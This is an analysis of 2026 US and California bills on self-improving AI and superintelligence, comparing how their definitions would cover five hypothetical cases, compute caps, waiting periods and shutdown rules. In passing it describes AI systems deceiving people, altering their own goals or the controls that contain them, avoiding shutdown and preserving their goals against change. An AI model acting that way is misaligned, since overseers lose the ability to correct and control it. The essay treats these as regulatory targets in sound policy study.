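*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the policy organisation Aspen Digital, traces most legal definitions of AI to four families. The oldest began with a 2018 US defence law that gives five alternative descriptions. One is a system "designed to think or act like a human", with neural networks as an example. The example is wrong if taken literally, because engineers design many neural networks to sort images or predict prices, not to think like people. But a system has to fit only one of the five descriptions, so the mistake can't exclude any system, though it can widen the definition.

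The broad definition also did little harm in its original setting, where it helped the Defense Department coordinate its work and justify spending. However, Cavello and colleagues found that drafters often reuse whole definitions, or combine parts of several, in laws with very different purposes. They also point out that since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, American courts defer less to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so a poor definition is harder to repair later.

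The final texts of the rules on medical software, the EU's rule on substantial modifications and SB 53's definition of weights are free of public confusion, which supports the idea that specialist drafters filter it out. But to show that drafters removed a confusion, researchers would have to find it in an earlier draft or in lawmakers' instructions to the drafters. The FDA's officials may never have held it, because they had been reviewing medical software for years.

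The public's picture of a humanlike machine still gets into the wording of legal definitions, but the effects depend on what each definition is for. Drafters have been most precise where a rule depends on a particular change, such as a new version of a diagnostic model, and least precise where they only needed a name for the whole field. The danger is greatest when someone copies a loose definition into a law with penalties. A ban on systems that "can learn from experience and improve performance", another phrase from the 2018 defence law, could cover both Company A's and Company B's tumour detectors, and nearly every language model ever trained.

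## The 2026 bills on self-improving AI

In 2026, American lawmakers proposed at least six measures that would ban, pause, limit or track AI that improves itself. Loose wording matters more in these bills than in a senator's post, because some of them carry heavy penalties. The Sanders bill could send people who build superintelligent AI to prison for up to 20 years and impose a "corporate death penalty" on companies, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who sponsors the bill in the House.

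| Proposal | Date | Main effect | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment by Rep. Brad Sherman | June 2026 | Adds AI with signs of self-awareness, "ambition" or self-improvement to an existing definition | Full text |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (Reps. Whitesides and Harrigan) | August 2026 | Federal tracking of how much AI research AI systems do | Official summary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | September 2026 | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on the most advanced AI | Official summary; news reports on the full text |
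| Human Control Over AI Act (Rep. Ro Khanna) | September 2026 | Ban on recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist | News report on a summary that Khanna gave to CNBC |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (California Sen. Josh Becker) | December 2026 | Limits on computing power for recursive self-improvement; a waiting period | News reports |
| Bill by California Sen. Jerry McNerney | December 2026 | Temporary pause on recursive self-improvement | News reports |

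Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the forerunner of these bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of the largest models to submit them to federal testing before release. The bill also defines superintelligence as AI that can pursue broad goals on its own for long periods, matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, and might be able to change its own functions in ways that escape human control. A system that can modify itself therefore doesn't meet the definition unless it is also highly capable and autonomous.

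### How the bills define their target

Sanders and Casar kept some of this wording but seem to have changed it between announcing the bill and releasing its text. The September 3 announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), called the bill "forthcoming". *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) noted that nobody outside had the full text. The summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks. The text released three weeks later covered systems that beat people at most tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), also uses "exceeds".

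A model might match people at 30 of 100 kinds of mental work and surpass them at none. The summary could cover this model, because 30 kinds is arguably a broad range, but the text as Stan describes it would not. Both versions also cover any AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how well it performs ordinary tasks.

Self-modification appears in a separate list. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. A company whose agent rewrites its own tools would be breaking the law under Roll Call's reading, but would only attract the regulator's attention under Stan's.

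Khanna's bill would prohibit models that "recursively self-improve" and models that independently alter their main goals or the controls for containing them and shutting them down, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

The part about shutdown controls is fairly precise, because people can check logs to see whether an agent edited the controls. The term "recursively self-improve" is much less precise. Khanna's ban would stop much of what leading AI companies do every day if the term has the broad meaning that Google DeepMind's chief used in November, but it would stop nothing that exists yet if the term has Anthropic's narrower meaning, which requires full autonomy.

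Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) shortened the name of the bill's target to "recursive AI". To a programmer, "recursive" describes any procedure that calls itself, a technique beginners learn.

The California bills raise the same problem. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) used "recursive self-improvement" to mean that AI systems "build more capable successors". A day later, the outlet's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) described it as AI improving itself "without human intervention". If agents design and train a new model but a manager approves each training run, the work fits the first description but not the second. Both descriptions come from a local news outlet, and the bills may define the term more carefully.

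### Five cases

Five hypothetical cases show how much a bill's coverage depends on its wording. Each takes place at a leading American AI company and involves a system with no other dangerous abilities. The sponsors mainly fear losing control of AI that builds stronger AI, so a definition is overinclusive if it covers a chatbot's notes about its users and underinclusive if it misses AI systems that train a successor. "Undecidable" means the wording in the summaries, reports or amendment supports either answer.

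| Wording | Chatbot that stores memories | Engineers train a model with AI-written code | Agent that edits its scaffold | Model that keeps learning in use | AI systems design and train a successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal: superintelligence that might change its own functions | No | No | Only if highly capable and autonomous | Only if highly capable and autonomous | Undecidable; underinclusive if a successor is a separate system |
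| Sanders–Casar: can modify its own functions | Undecidable | No | Yes; overinclusive as a ban | Yes; overinclusive as a ban | Undecidable; underinclusive if a successor is a separate system |
| Khanna: recursively self-improves | Probably not | Undecidable | Undecidable | Probably not | Yes |
| Sherman: may show a sign of self-awareness, "ambition" or self-preservation | Undecidable | Undecidable | Probably; overinclusive | Undecidable | Yes |
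| Becker: AI systems build more capable successors | No | Undecidable | Hardly affected; underinclusive for large gains | Hardly affected; underinclusive for large gains | Yes |
| McNerney: improves itself without human intervention | Undecidable | No | Undecidable | Yes; overinclusive | Only if nobody intervenes; underinclusive |
| Whitesides–Harrigan: AI autonomously develops later models | No | In part, by measuring unreviewed work | No | No | Yes |

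Engineers' use of AI-written code is the case with the largest practical effect, since leading companies already work this way. Three of the proposals give no way to determine whether they cover it. Two well-informed engineers could give a company lawyer opposite answers about whether a day's work was legal under Khanna's ban.

The phrase "its own functions" covers an agent that gives itself a better tool for editing text, but it may miss a thousand agents that train a far more capable model, because the new model is a separate system. The phrase fits automated AI research less well than it fits Yudkowsky's picture of a program that rewrites itself.

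The Sanders bill closes most of this gap with a compute threshold. Its pause would cover any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, whether a person or an AI designed the training run. A successor trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the pause but not under California's SB 53, which starts at 10^26. The pause would end, however, once the new federal department has its staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department, and its rules would have to address successors.

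McNerney's pause, as Focal News describes it, would cover a model that updates its weights every night without supervision, even if the updates only make it slightly better at reading X-rays. In the most dangerous case, a company could easily avoid the pause by having one employee click "approve" before each training run. Limiting the bill to the most advanced models, as Becker's does, would exclude the X-ray model but wouldn't stop companies from avoiding the pause this way.

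### Sherman's amendment

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026) contains the only one of these definitions that lists self-improvement as a sign of a mental trait. Sherman, a California Democrat, wanted to add a sentence to a definition on page 1082 of a committee print, the version of a bill that the House Rules Committee prepares for debate. The amendment cites the defined term only by page and line, without naming it, but its opening words, "Such term also includes an artificial intelligence process", suggest that the term already referred to some kind of AI.

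The amendment's effect depends on how the rest of the bill uses that term. A broad definition does little harm if the term is used only to specify what an agency should study, but it could block ordinary products if the term triggers a prohibition. The amendment is labeled "Discussion Draft". The Rules Committee decides which amendments the House may vote on, and the amendment's presence on the committee's website shows only that Sherman submitted it.

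The new sentence would cover any AI process that "may possess" at least one of four things:

- **A.** the ability to threaten the continuity of government, or to make people lose control on a large scale over advanced AI, vital infrastructure or the main work of government;
- **B.** at least one of the "indicator properties" of self-awareness;
- **C.** one or more indicator properties of ambition;
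- **D.** one or more indicator properties of self-preservation as a strategy, avoiding shutdown, or something the text calls "instrumental goal presentation".

The definition requires only that a process may show a sign of self-awareness, not that it actually shows one or is self-aware. Researchers who study AI consciousness use the term "indicator properties" for features that make consciousness more likely according to some scientific theory. They usually look for many such features and don't treat any single one as decisive.

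One of Sherman's two signs of self-awareness is the capacity to "maintain and use an internal model of itself over time". A warehouse robot does this when it keeps track of its battery and the position of its arm. A chatbot might too, if its memory contained the note "I tend to give answers that are too long". The other sign is "self referencing consciousness", for which no accepted test exists.

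The list under "ambition" contains misalignment, recursively self-improving AI, hacking, and deception to achieve uncontrollable goals. The first three don't require ambition. A model that flatters users against its developers' wishes is misaligned, but it isn't necessarily seeking power. AI systems may train a successor because engineers told them to, and an AI agent may hack a bank's network because the bank told it to find weak points.

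The definition still covers self-improving AI despite this mistake, because the amendment lists it by name. But the mistake could lead officials to look for the wrong evidence. An inspector who expected self-improving AI to show ambition might clear an obedient system that was quickly building stronger models that nobody could check.

The parts about losing human control and avoiding shutdown are much better, because they describe abilities and behaviour that evaluators can test. But "instrumental goal presentation" has no clear meaning. It is probably a mistake for "goal preservation", the idea that a system pursuing a goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal.

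Sherman's other work suggests where the vocabulary came from. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Rep. Sherman's office, describes a separate bill to fund research into monitoring and preventing self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication in AI. It warns that AI could become a "creature" with its own objectives. Sherman developed that bill in consultation with Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares's argument is about the goals an AI's behaviour serves, and doesn't require the AI to be conscious.

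The amendment therefore seems to mix expert vocabulary with a popular image of AI as a living creature. It is the clearest example among these proposals of public confusion reaching a legal draft. Some of its breadth was probably deliberate, because a lawmaker who wants to act before a danger is certain would naturally write "may possess". Loose categories do less harm in the research bill, where scientists could refine them before anyone faced a penalty.

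### Limits on computing power and time

Other proposals regulate acts that outsiders can measure. According to Focal News' first report, Becker's bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest companies spend on recursive self-improvement. These companies would report monthly how much computing power goes to safety and how much to new capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports. California's emergency services office would review the limits every quarter.

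A share of computing power sounds precise, but somebody has to decide which work counts. Suppose a company divides its computing power like this:

| Use | Share |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50% |
| Training and experiments that engineers plan, with AI-written code | 30% |
| Experiments that AI agents design and people approve | 15% |
| Experiments that AI agents design and run without approval | 5% |

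If any work done with AI help counts as recursive self-improvement, the company devotes 50% of its computing hours to it. That share falls to 20% if only work designed by agents counts, and to 5% if only unsupervised work counts. Under a 10% cap, the company would comply only under the last definition. Enforcing the cap therefore requires a definition of recursive self-improvement, after which a regulator can count the computing hours.

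A cap on the share also lets a company use more chips for this work as it grows. If the company has 100,000 chips, a 10% cap allows it to use 10,000. If it triples its chips, the cap allows 30,000. The quarterly review could correct for this by lowering the percentage.

Focal News' second report gives a different account, in which the emergency services office could impose limits only after certain findings, for example that AI progress was becoming too fast for developers to control. It could then restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, delay the internal use of new models, or make companies devote a share of their computing power to reducing risks. Such findings would be hard to make in time. METR's study of Anthropic took weeks and still left the size of the speed-up uncertain. A fixed cap wouldn't require such findings, but it would apply even when progress was slow.

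Becker's bill also requires companies to wait before using a new model internally to train others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. His plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

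A waiting period has an advantage over a ban on self-improvement, because it applies no matter how independently the model works. It covers even a new model that only writes code for its successor, since that model is helping to build it. The wait also slows a runaway process far more than ordinary progress. If a round of development normally takes 120 days, adding 90 days makes it 75% longer. If AI had cut the round to 10 days, the same wait would make it ten times as long. No company could complete more than about four such rounds a year. These figures assume that work stops during the wait. A company could continue with its older models, so the real delay would be shorter.

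The weak point is the phrase "much stronger". Suppose a rule defined it as at least 30% better than the previous model on some index. A company could release five models in a row, each 10% better than the last, and gain 61% (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61) without having to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through the waiting period. The third model would then trigger the rule, since 1.1^3 is about 1.33.

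The Whitesides–Harrigan bill provides only for measurement. Its title refers to self-improving AI, but *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Rep. George Whitesides' office, shows that its subject is automated AI research. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would track how well AI systems develop later models on their own. It could also request companies' internal estimates of how much work AI completed without human review.

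A broad definition does little harm here, because at worst a company is asked an unnecessary question. But the transparency rules apply to companies that have testing agreements with the government, and the centre could "request" the figures rather than demand them. Companies could also lower the figure for unreviewed work by having employees approve results without reading them.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, does not address self-improvement. It would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, to report incidents and to preserve records, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Moran had asked about automated AI research at the 2025 House hearing, so he probably left it out knowingly. A shutdown rule works the same way whether engineers or other AI systems built the model, though it doesn't slow development. California's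 package also includes emergency shutdown plans, KTVU reports.

### Capture, enforcement and China

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford resident evaluators and risk assessments that might ruin a small competitor. But a rule that benefits Anthropic isn't necessarily bad, and lawmakers can limit the advantage by exempting small companies. Becker says his bill would apply only to the five laboratories moving fastest. Khanna says he based his bill on talks with nonprofits, including METR and Palisade Research, rather than on what AI executives asked for.

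The charge of regulatory capture may apply better to licensing. Khanna's agency would license training and deployment, and Sanders's department would issue charters. An established company with experienced lawyers will usually get a licence faster than a newcomer. If the threshold stays at 10^25 operations while computing gets cheaper, more newcomers will need a licence.

Critics also doubt that anyone could enforce the lines these bills draw. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Current models can deceive people and some agents can rewrite their own tools, so this objection is strong if the precursor traits trigger a ban, but much weaker if they only trigger closer monitoring. Sanders and Casar could answer it by stating what each trait would trigger.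 Their summary already mentions an intermediate option, in which the agency supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as getting around shutdown commands, without banning the whole system.

Enforcement also depends on information that only the companies have. Khanna would place independent auditors inside every leading laboratory and have them report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled logging, safeguards or containment would face criminal penalties. These measures are more reliable than companies' own reports, but auditors would still need to know what to look for. They could confirm that nobody had switched off the logs and still be unable to tell whether the logs showed recursive self-improvement.

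The objection about China is that American limits would let Chinese companies catch up. According to Roll Call, Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He also said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Anyone who uses the word that way could mistake a ban on superintelligence for a ban on all AI, including chatbots and medical software. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

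Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it doesn't answer the point about China. The bill addresses that point more directly, since it would require the State Department and the new AI department to seek international agreements to ban superintelligence. Khanna's bill also calls for enforceable agreements and targeted export controls.

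Campaigners are also seeking similar laws abroad, though none of these would bind China. In Britain, one supporter of a ban called superintelligence a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries.

The objection matters more the longer the delay. It is serious for the Sanders bill, whose pause would begin immediately and last until a federal department was ready. A 90-day wait would give a competitor much less time, and monitoring would give it almost none. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network even argues that the ability to shut agents down would help American companies, because customers would trust them with more important work. He may be right about commercial AI, but that ability wouldn't help a company that had to stop training new models.

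### Where the flaws come from

The summary of Khanna's bill leaves "recursively self-improve" undefined, probably because experts use the term both for a model that edits itself and for agents that train a successor. The nonprofits he consulted know the difference. He also separately mentions objectives, containment and shutdown controls, which suggests that somebody had thought about what a model might change. The full bill may define the term.

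The Sanders bill looks deliberately broad. Sanders said he wanted to "hit the brakes", and the pause covers every system above the threshold, whatever it can do. Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, which gives its sponsors less reason to make concessions. The wording apparently changed from "match or exceed" to "exceed", which suggests that someone noticed the earlier version covered too much.

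The trait of modifying "its own functions" resembles a condition in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which applied only when the change could escape human control. Neither Roll Call nor Stan mentions that limit in the new bill. If Sanders and Casar dropped it, they broadened the condition by reusing only part of a definition. Cavello and colleagues found this practice in many AI laws.

Becker's bill depends on the same disputed term as Khanna's, but it does not seem to rest on a belief that AI rewrites itself. A limit on computing power makes sense only if better models come from experiments and training runs. His office's announcement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, uses the word "pacing", and CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* refers to "speed limits". Both terms describe how fast AI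 is developed, not what a model does to itself. The reports on McNerney's pause include too little of its wording to show whether the problems with it come from the bill or from journalists.

The most likely explanation for the weak powers in the Whitesides–Harrigan bill is political compromise. Whitesides is a Democrat and Harrigan a Republican, and both parties can accept a bill limited to collecting figures from companies more easily than a ban. But both congressmen may want better information before they restrict anything. Whitesides said that Washington is "flying blind" on how quickly companies are handing research over to machines.

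In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposes starting instead with a special committee of members from both houses. It names automated AI research and development as the danger, which avoids the question of whether an AI has changed "itself". The committee could agree on one definition before several other committees write their own, but this would take time, and the think tank calls the threat time-sensitive. Reporting duties don't have to wait for that definition. Companies can start counting computing hours and unreviewed experiments now, and the figures would help Congress decide what the definition should cover.
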